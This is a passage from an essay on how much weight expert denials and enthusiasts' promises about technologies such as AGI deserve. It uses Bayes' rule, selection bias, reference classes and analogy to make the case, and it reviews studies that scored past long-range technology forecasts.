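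Experts disagree about whether AGI is possible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many doubters, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who stressed the "enormity and complexity" of building a machine with a mind and will of its own. On the other side, a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten names Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all leading AI researchers. They warn of the dangers of advanced AI, which would be odd if they thought nobody could build it. The phrase "impossible, or at least remote" also combines a claim about feasibility with one about timing. Someone who expects AGI in sixty years may be badly wrong, but he is not calling it impossible, as Comte did with knowledge of what stars are made of.

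A list of past errors does not prove that superintelligent AI is possible. Alexander unkindly paraphrases the argument that it does as: since at least one thing turned out to be possible, superintelligent AI must be possible too.

The mild conclusion is more reasonable, but if old mistakes discredit expert opinion in general, they discredit Hinton's warnings as well as Brooks's doubts. Optimists who want to keep relying on Hinton need a reason to think that experts go wrong mainly when they deny that something can be done. A list made up entirely of wrong denials is not such a reason.

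Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue from AI's own history, which is at least a closer comparison than aircraft. They call it a mistake to be confident that something in AI is impossible, because people a generation ago would have thought much of what exists today impossible. But they also warn that sceptics about AI's dangers take a risk when they use the past to predict its future. Using the past to argue against those sceptics is just as risky.

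### The argument from broken promises

Pessimists about AGI reason in the same way from the opposite cases.

1. Enthusiasts promised a technology.
2. The technology did not arrive.
3. Enthusiasts now promise AGI.
4. So their promises count for little. Bolder speakers conclude that AGI will never arrive.

The second step of this argument may be true only until a certain date, as with Babbage's engine. The technologies are also missing for different reasons. Flying cars lacked buyers and fusion lacked a way to hold heat in, so neither case shows that experts were wrong to believe in the underlying physics.

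The people making the promises also differ. Alex Lewyt sold vacuum cleaners, and his promise of a nuclear-powered one is weak evidence about the judgement of people who build AI systems for a living. Like him, they have a commercial interest in what they promise, which is a fair reason to discount it. That is a better reason than his mistake, and it would apply even if he had never made it.

Alexander examines an argument similar to the bold conclusion. Someone had argued online that people once feared coffee, that coffee turned out to be safe, and that AI will therefore be safe too. Alexander compares this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because a foolish person once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He adds that the fear of coffee was not foolish. Kings and queens worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution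 and the French Revolution.

Alexander then noticed that he had liked Russell's story about Rutherford, and he could not find much difference between the two arguments. Either might work as a reminder of a general pattern. But people have also ignored correct warnings, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, and experts have rightly called perpetual motion impossible. He writes that anyone using the pattern would have to show that claims of impossibility are wrong more often than right. He admits that this standard would rule out more than ninety per cent of public argument.

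His standard is close to the right one, but counting failed and accurate denials does not quite measure what a denial is worth.

### What a fallible expert's denial is worth

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the proper measure. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds are a probability of 50 per cent, and odds of 1 to 3 are 25 per cent. The rule is:

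odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence supports a claim only when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists this principle among the theorem's consequences.

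*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, or the probability from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. This makes the test worth having even though it gives many healthy patients a false alarm.

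An expert's denial that a technology is feasible works like a positive result on a test for infeasibility. In an invented example, the technology starts at even odds of being feasible, and experts call 30 per cent of feasible technologies and 90 per cent of infeasible ones infeasible. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, so the odds of feasibility fall to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.

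Counting gives the same result. Suppose experts call 30 of 100 feasible technologies impossible, along with 90 of 100 infeasible ones. Of the 120 technologies they rule out, 30, or a quarter, are feasible. Those 30 mistakes are enough to fill a book, but anyone who ignored these experts would discard good information. It is also informative when they don't rule a technology out, because 70 of those 80 technologies, or 87.5 per cent, are feasible.

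Other error rates give other answers, again starting from 50 per cent:

| Feasible technologies that experts deny | Infeasible technologies that experts deny | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Probability of feasibility after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1/90 | about 1% |
| 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 25% |
| 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

If experts reject ideas that work as often as ideas that don't, their rejection is no evidence that an idea will fail, even if their record is excellent. thezvi's *Rock is Strong* retells Alexander's story of a security guard in a building that almost nobody would want to rob. The guard learns to blame every noise on the wind. He is nearly always right, but his employer learns nothing from his reports because he would say the same thing whatever caused the noise. A physicist who dismissed every proposed invention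 without reading about it would also be right most of the time. To judge whether experts' rejections are informative, we need to know how the same experts treat ideas that do work.

Alexander's standard needs a correction because the starting odds also matter. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 technologies are feasible and that experts make errors at the same rates as in the worked example. They wrongly deny that 270 are feasible and rightly deny that 90 are, so their wrong denials outnumber their right ones three to one. A denial still lowers the probability that a technology is feasible from 90 per cent to 75.

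An expert's denial raises the probability that a technology is feasible only if experts deny feasible technologies more often than infeasible ones. Clarke's first law, read literally, implies that they do, for anyone who starts at even odds. If "very probably wrong" means a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, distinguished elderly scientists must deny feasible technologies nine times as often as infeasible ones, and a government could use their denials to choose research projects.

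Clarke's law could still be true if nearly all the technologies that scientists consider are feasible. With about 27 of every 28 feasible, the experts in the worked example would be wrong in nine out of ten denials, even though each denial would still make the technology less likely to be feasible. Clarke's hand-picked examples cannot show whether the real proportion is close to that.

The same arithmetic applies to promises. Suppose enthusiasts promise 95 per cent of the technologies that arrive within thirty years and 80 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of a promise is then about 1.2, which raises a 50 per cent probability only to 54 per cent. People with that record deserve very little trust, but their promise still isn't evidence against the technology. Discrediting a witness normally just removes his testimony. Pessimists who have shown that AI companies exaggerate,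 and optimists who have shown that professors are stuffy, have each weakened the other side's evidence without adding any of their own.

Several denials are stronger evidence than one only if the experts reached them independently. In the worked example, three independent denials would multiply the odds by 1/27. If two of the three experts were relying on Newcomb's authority, as many Americans did, the three denials count as one.

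A single wrong denial proves that confident denial by experts is not conclusive. If experts never denied a feasible technology, the likelihood ratio of a denial would be zero, and one denial would settle any question for good. But experts did deny that the aeroplane was feasible. A single error proves nothing more, because experts who wrongly denied only one feasible technology in a hundred, as in the table's first row, would still occasionally make an error like Newcomb's. Alexander compares this to a lottery, where someone who is sure that his ticket will lose has no reason to become less sure when he hears about a past winner.

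Alexander also thinks that few people claim complete certainty, so there is little for a counterexample to refute. Lee De Forest came close to claiming it in his remark about the Moon. The difference between zero and one per cent can also matter a great deal when people decide on precautions. Rabi made a similar point to Fermi about a ten per cent chance.

### How collectors choose their cases

A long list of technologies that experts wrongly called impossible usually doesn't show how often such claims were wrong. Suppose experts have called 100 technologies impossible. Whether 30 or 90 of them later arrive, a collector who wants 20 embarrassing cases can find them and will publish much the same list. The list is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

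If the collector drew 20 of the 100 denied technologies at random, he should expect about 6 arrivals in the first history and 18 in the second. The chance that all 20 had arrived would be roughly one in ten in the second history and less than one in a trillion in the first. A list of 20 arrivals would therefore be almost decisive evidence for the second history if the cases were drawn at random, but it is nearly worthless as evidence when the collector chose them because they had arrived.

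A longer list of past errors does not help. Scott Alexander's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) opens with a series of scandals involving cardiologists, including one in Maryland who performed more than 500 unnecessary and dangerous operations for money. A large profession will have such cases whether or not its members are worse than other doctors. Alexander gives a more extreme example in a passage that Econlib (2015) reprints. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand were a robber, someone could give a million true examples of Chinese robbers to support a false stereotype.

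How someone chose an example affects how much it proves, even when there is only one. Alexander imagines someone citing Russia's good tanks as a reason to expect it to win its war with Ukraine. If a hundred factors matter about equally in war, either side is bound to be ahead in some of them. A partisan looking for Russian strengths would have found one whichever side was likely to win, so his report should barely change the listener's expectations. The same fact from someone who had picked a factor at random would deserve a little more weight.

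Social scientists call choosing cases by their outcome "selection on the dependent variable". *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) illustrates the problem with a population of successes and failures, some of which share a feature. Someone who looks only at the successes with that feature cannot tell whether it helped. In the study, participants saw successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and were then asked to bet on a new company. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout, even though participants recognised that the examples were biased. Clarke's readers may likewise be swayed by his cases even when they know he selected them.

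Selective memory also skews lists of past errors. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that people remember humiliating expert errors more vividly than warnings that helped prevent a disaster. Another adds that people count some successful warnings as errors, such as those about the ozone layer and the Year 2000 computer bug, because the disaster never came. Hardly anyone retells the cases in which someone called a technology impossible and was right.

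The astronomer Carl Sagan objected to defending fringe beliefs by pointing to ridiculed geniuses, a habit he describes in a passage quoted in *Top 12 Carl Sagan Quotes*. People laughed at Columbus, the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown", he wrote in *Broca's Brain*, as quoted by Today in Science History. By Bayes' rule, ridicule supports a claim only if true claims are more likely to be ridiculed than false ones.

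Sagan's reply shows that being ridiculed isn't evidence of being right, but it doesn't show that the people laughing are good judges. Columbus is also an awkward example of someone proved right. The scholars who doubted him were correct that Asia was much too far away to reach by sailing west, and he survived because an unexpected continent was in the way.

### Which past cases to compare with AGI

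Someone who recorded every past case, both successes and failures, would still have to decide what counts as a case. The set of past cases we compare with a new one is called its reference class. The reference class problem is that every new case belongs to many such sets, and we reach different conclusions depending on which one we use.

Figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Bayes show how much the choice of group can matter. Of about 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, some 2.4 million, or 0.9 per cent, died that year. Among those aged 75 or over, 8.2 per cent died. An 80-year-old American belongs to both groups, and his chance of dying looks about nine times as high in the second as in the first. The narrower group is the better guide, but he may also be a smoker, married and a retired miner, and each further detail puts him in a new group with a new rate.

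An insurer can tolerate this because even quite narrow groups contain thousands of people. AGI belongs to no such group. It can be classed as a technology that some experts have called impossible, a technology that enthusiasts have promised, a piece of software, or an attempt to copy something that nature already does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, gives the example of someone unsure whether to think of AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species. Those two classes have very different histories, so choosing between them settles most of the argument before anyone counts past cases.

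Better statistics will not remove the difficulty. In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A bank that scores a million loans can check its predictions against the loans that defaulted, but AGI forecasters have no comparable set of outcomes to check.

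Kokotajlo's essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about how people misuse the term "outside view". It originally meant setting aside the details of a case and using statistics from a reference class of similar cases, a method with a good record in forecasting. He found people also applying the term to trend lines, deference to experts and distrust of strange ideas, and guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He describes an analogy as like a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities, and objects when people call it an "outside view" to give it the statistical method's credibility.

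Kokotajlo also quotes someone who held that people must rely on the outside view to understand AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since past cases help most when there are plenty of them. One rough test of whether past cases are a good guide is whether the new case is about as similar to them as they are to each other. Shopping trips pass this test easily. Aircraft, reactors and Moon rockets differ enough from each other that it is hard to say whether AGI is an outlier or to learn much from their average.

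### What makes an analogy a good one

There are too few cases for statistics, so the argument has to rest on how well one or two past cases match AGI. In the usual form of such an argument, two things are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good arguments of this form from bad ones.

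Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would expect congruent line segments to do so. Extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that something might live on Mars. Mars today resembles those lakes more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold hinders life, so the ancient planet is the better candidate.

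In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy. The two things compared must share observable properties. In the familiar case, those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the new case. And the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, that analogy stopped being acceptable when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

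Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attract electricity and suggested that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he could not say how the twelve shared properties caused this attraction.

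Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposed a looser standard in 2010. The known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred, whether that connection is a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

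By either standard, "experts denied it" is a poor basis for comparing AGI with the aeroplane. The Wrights succeeded because they had better lift data, a light engine and a way to steer, not because Newcomb was sceptical. Anyone who uses their case has to identify the equivalents in AI. "Enthusiasts promised it" is no better a basis for comparing AGI with fusion. A pessimist has to identify an obstacle in AI that could delay it the way leaking heat delayed fusion.

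Birds are a more useful comparison because they are heavier than air and can fly, which proves that no law of nature forbids heavier-than-air flight. Human brains similarly show that matter can support general intelligence. A working natural example is evidence that a technology is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence about when people will build it, since they had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

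The encyclopedia article also distinguishes between analogies that give a claim some degree of probability and those that only show it deserves investigation. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the Sun and turn on their axes, and he called it "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them. His analogy was enough to justify pointing a telescope at Mars, but not to estimate the probability of finding life there. Most comparisons between AGI and the aeroplane likewise show only that AGI deserves investigation, even when the people who make them go on to predict the year it will arrive.

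## Past technology forecasts scored in bulk

Researchers can avoid the bias of hand-picked lists of blunders by collecting forecasts under a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then judging them. Several groups have done this for long-range technology forecasts. The hit rates they found range from 3 per cent to 89 per cent, partly because the groups defined "forecast" and "hit" differently.

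### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently score each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet but still might. About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, meaning their average score was 2 or lower. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the exercise for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

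That was a fairly strict test, since a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. The judges differed greatly over how many of the innovations had arrived. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". They gave the best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers, and the worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

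The list included only innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected, and the scale had no score for one that came early, so the panel could identify only forecasts that were too optimistic. By Albright's count, at least 55 to 60 per cent of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. The economist John Kay, looking back at the list, thought that anyone who had projected the pace of the mid-1960s forward would have expected far more progress than occurred, except in electronics, where they would have expected too little.

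Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given each of the hundred "very likely" innovations more than 83 per cent. Muehlhauser thinks they meant 90 to 95 per cent. Getting 45 of the hundred right over 33 years may be respectable, but it is about half the number they would have expected if Muehlhauser is right.

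### Military technology for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the best score of any of these studies. Kott and Perconti searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts of warfare in 2020 and chose five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements about ground warfare from these sources. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments in all. A technology counted as available if anyone in the developed world had qualified a working system through tests, put it on sale or used it in the field, even experimentally.

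The average score was 0.76, with partial credit for partly true statements. If a score of at least a half counts as a hit, 66 of the 81 statements (81 per cent) were hits. The paper's figure of 89 per cent includes any forecast that pointed to a field of research that had made real advances and was still active. By that standard, Homi Bhabha's prediction of controlled fusion within two decades would also count as a hit, because fusion research has advanced and is still active 71 years later.

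Even the 76 per cent figure should be treated with caution. Kott and Perconti sensibly left out statements that were too vague to assess, but some of those they kept were easy. One, from a book published in 2000, was that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Where a forecaster had written that a technology might be available if research went well, they shortened this to a statement that it would be, so a hedged guess counted as a full hit if the technology arrived and a full miss if it didn't. They did not measure whether technologies came earlier or later than expected. They were also the chief scientist and director of the Army's research laboratory, so they had some stake in the finding that such forecasts are useful.

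### Two counts by the same consultancy

The Tauri Group, a consultancy, produced much lower figures. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, analysed about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. Forecasts that failed on timing were as likely to be too early as too late.

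Open Philanthropy then paid for a larger study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Researchers at the company looked up what had happened, and a senior analyst checked their work. They could determine the outcome of 435 forecasts, of which 152, or 35 per cent, succeeded under the same 30 per cent rule. For technology alone, 47 of 128 succeeded, or 37 per cent.

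This is far above the earlier 14 per cent, and the choice of documents probably explains part of the difference. Two NASA reports on space supplied 65 of the forecasts and 34 of the hits, and NASA had some power to make its own forecasts come true. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, only about 21 per cent of the other technology forecasts succeeded.

In the larger study, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were about as accurate as forecasts for ten years ahead. But the scoring rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years in either direction and still count as correct, while a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine.

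The results don't support Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method did better than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17 per cent of the time, while the study put the success rate of a random guess at 21 per cent. The study tested for methods that were clearly worse than guessing and found none, but that doesn't show that expert forecasts were better than guessing.

Nearly all those expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Most of the events its experts predicted had not happened, but those that did came an average of about six years earlier than expected. Some of these early arrivals may be misreadings of the forecasts. For example, one forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had already been in use since 1942.

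### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but had not become famous for being right, and these three were famous for their fiction. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of what the three had published outside fiction, and searched them for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. It hired people to score the predictions as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. Most predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky's tables cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

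| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

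The three were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy and culture. Of their predictions about capabilities alone, 110 were right and 106 wrong, or 51 per cent right. Of the rest, 61 were right and 112 wrong, or 35 per cent right.

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, writes that in Arb's view the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky thinks their forecasts were mediocre as a group, and Heinlein's worse, but he rejects the idea that their record is a warning against predicting the long-run future. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important for humanity, and people often objected that nobody can foresee such things.

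### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

The engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Several others had made predictions too vague to grade or had hardly any that had come due.

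The easiest difference to measure is how near misses are scored. Karnofsky left them out of his percentages, whereas Luu counts them as wrong. As the table shows, counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers the three writers' score from 44 per cent to 37. Luu would have discarded the truly ambiguous cases, so a figure scored by Luu's rules would fall between the two, which is still several times Dixon's score.

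Vague wording matters more. Luu found that Arb had scored as "unambiguously right" two passages that Luu would not have counted as predictions, since neither could have turned out false. One said that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity to the fullest, and the other was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Arb itself noted that the predictions were usually very vague. Luu also points out that Karnofsky compared them with modern forecasts that have dates and probabilities. Luu is clearly right on this point, but nobody knows what the three writers' hit rate would be until all the predictions are rescored.

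Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which forecasters they chose. Kurzweil became known for bold claims, such as his 2001 prediction that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. A list of famous futurists will contain many people like that. Asimov's career did not depend on startling anyone with his non-fiction. Luu found few good forecasters on Wikipedia's list, so Luu added some from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 4.5 out of 9. Luu concludes that deep knowledge of a subject makes for better forecasts. The idea is plausible, but the added forecasters are weak evidence for it because Luu picked them for having been right, which Luu admits could introduce bias.

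Hindsight affects both reviews. Arb's scorers already knew what had happened when they guessed how surprising each prediction had been at the time, on a scale from generally known to prescient. In 1964, Clarke forecast that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth, even without knowing where those friends were. Arb first gave this forecast one of the two highest difficulty ratings, then lowered it. Karnofsky still thinks the forecast was impressive. Luu dismisses Kurzweil's correct predictions as boring, such as the one that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, but that judgment is also easier to make in hindsight.

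Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who does the scoring. An admirer counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, or 86 per cent in total. Luu's 7 per cent comes from the list of predictions that the admirer had cited. Karnofsky relied on two other reviews, in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and 2019, and called the record somewhere between mediocre and fine. He reported that 52 per cent of the predictions about 2019 were flatly false. Luu objects that this figure pools the votes of raters who could skip any predictions they liked. When each prediction's ratings are averaged, only 3 of the 105 are rated true and 32 false.

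Forecasters who score their own predictions also tend to give themselves high marks. The futurist Andy Hines rated his and his colleagues' forecasts about 67 per cent accurate, but says that reading about Albright's outside panel made him less confident in that result.

Luu is more convincing than Karnofsky on scoring, and Karnofsky's conclusion is weaker than his numbers make it look. But Karnofsky was arguing only that thoughtful people can sometimes foresee technology thirty years away. A hit rate well below 44 per cent would be enough to show that if the hits were hard to guess, though he concedes that there is no clear benchmark for how hard they were.

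### Why so few long-range forecasts can be scored

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists the missing benchmark as one of seven problems. Muehlhauser studied the record of past forecasts and found that he could learn little of value from it.

Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Others are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them. The Mullins study tried to test a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people 15 and over. In all, the study could check 57 per cent of the forecasts rated clear enough to assess, and nobody knows whether the rest were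 more or less accurate.

Even a precise forecast can pass or fail depending on the scoring rule. In 1972 forecasters expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it didn't reach 380 until around 2006. The forecast missed its date but still counts as correct under the Tauri Group's rule, which allows a margin of 30 per cent of the forecast's length. For a 28-year forecast, that extends the deadline to 2008.

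Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90. Usually, no one can tell whether the forecasts were hard, either. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the public bets that he reports, but Luu thinks he did so mostly by taking the safe side against people with wild opinions. A fair comparison would need a second set of forecasts on the same questions, such as a poll taken at the time or a simple extension of past trends, and these seldom exist. Fye and Mullins used random guesses as benchmarks, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing.

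He also complains that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their work, and that few studies can show which methods caused better results. He doubts how far old exercises apply to forecasters who now train themselves to judge their own uncertainty. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert judgement avoid many of these faults, but the "long-term" forecasts in his 2005 results mostly covered three to five years.

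Recent publications have added little new data. Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) restates their earlier result for NATO readers as "76% or better". New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) revisits a 2012 Tauri Group report. Language models may make scoring less laborious. The post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes an attempt to automate parts of Arb's method, with promising early results. Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools for better reasoning, has gathered Elon Musk's predictions by searching his posts for words such as "predict" and "forecast".

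*How accurate are your forecasts* (Hines, 2009) describes a 1997 book that Hines wrote with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie about how science and technology would reshape the world by 2025. Eighteen large organisations sponsored the project and insisted on the writers' single best guess. The book's forecasts would make a good test now that 2025 has arrived, and an outside panel like Albright's could score them.

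### Computing compared with other fields

| Study | Forecasts and horizon | Judges | Hit rate | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, over 33 years | Eight outside experts | About 45% | Expected too much; the list held only promises |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, over 20 to 30 years | Ten US Army scientists | 76%, 81% or 89% | Not measured |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, mostly up to 20 years | Tauri Group researchers | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Early and late equally often |
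| Mullins | 435, over 10 years or more | Company researchers | 35%; technology 37% | Early and late equally often, among events that happened |
| Karnofsky, from Arb's scores | 458, over 30 years or more | Hired scorers | 44%, or 37% with ambiguous cases as misses | Not measured |
| Luu | Three gradable futurists, various horizons | Luu alone | 3% to 10% | Mostly expected too much, too soon |

The hit rates in the table are not comparable with each other. Comparing fields within one study is safer, because the same judges applied the same rule to each field. Three studies did this, and all found that forecasters did better on computing. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for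 weapons, vehicles and protection. They calculate that a gap this large is unlikely to have arisen by chance. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable before 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend that was already visible. This fits most of the evidence, but several of Luu's futurists also went wrong by extending trends. Dixon expected falling prices to give homes a large number of telephone lines by 2005. He was roughly right about the price but wrong about how people would respond to it.

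This is only mildly encouraging for AGI. The successes in computing were mostly forecasts that known kinds of machine would become cheaper, smaller and more common. A forecast of AGI also depends on what cheaper computing will make possible, which price trends alone cannot show.

### Whether and when

Mullins's data allow a rough comparison of how well forecasters judged feasibility and timing. Leaving out 12 extreme cases, 236 of 423 forecast events (56 per cent) had happened by the date of the study, and 152 (36 per cent) had happened within the permitted margin. The second group is part of the first, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. Of the 271 failures, 84 were events that happened at the wrong time and 187 were events that had not happened at all, so bad timing accounts for less than a third of the failures.

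The 187 are not a list of things that proved impossible, because the forecasts cover all six subjects and many are about quantities such as population or national income. Even a technology forecast can be scored "had not happened" because nobody wanted the technology. The study's rules count a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as true, but not a forecast that they would be commonplace by then.

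The finding that errors were equally early and late also needs this correction. Researchers can measure how late an event was only if it eventually happened, so they left out the 187 that had not. If some of those events do happen, they will all be late, and forecasters will turn out to have been too optimistic overall.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. In the later study, however, 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on numerical trends. Almost all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, and the two methods dealt with different subjects, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

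### Promises and denials

These studies show that promises about technology often fail, and in most of the collections more than half did. The collections contain too few denials to show whether denials fail more or less often than promises.

Kott and Perconti's list includes a handful of forecasts that a technology would not arrive, all from one book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He expected, for example, that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. Other forecasters on the same list expected aircraft to carry both. Kott and Perconti don't score these negative forecasts separately. Heinlein correctly ruled out time travel, which Karnofsky reasonably considers too obvious to earn much credit. Luu looked briefly at well-known pessimists and thought they had been no more accurate than the optimists, but most of them were predicting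 disasters rather than denying that a machine would work.

The most balanced collection is a small study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti describe. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. By 2011 five of the 18 predictions had proved wrong. The summary doesn't give the number of negative predictions among those five, so the failure rate for negative predictions could be anywhere from 0 to 56 per cent.

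Someone who had denied that each item on Kahn and Wiener's list would arrive by 2000 would have been right about 55 per cent of the time, more often than Kahn and Wiener were, though a real sceptic chooses what to deny. Those denials, like O'Hanlon's, would only have been about whether something would arrive by a given date. An expert who says that AGI is impossible is making a stronger claim, and none of these collections gives an error rate for such claims.

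To find that rate, someone would have to collect statements that a technology was impossible, including forgotten ones about technologies that never arrived. Kott and Perconti acknowledge a related gap, which they consider common in this kind of research. They checked whether forecast technologies arrived, but did not count those that arrived without a forecast.

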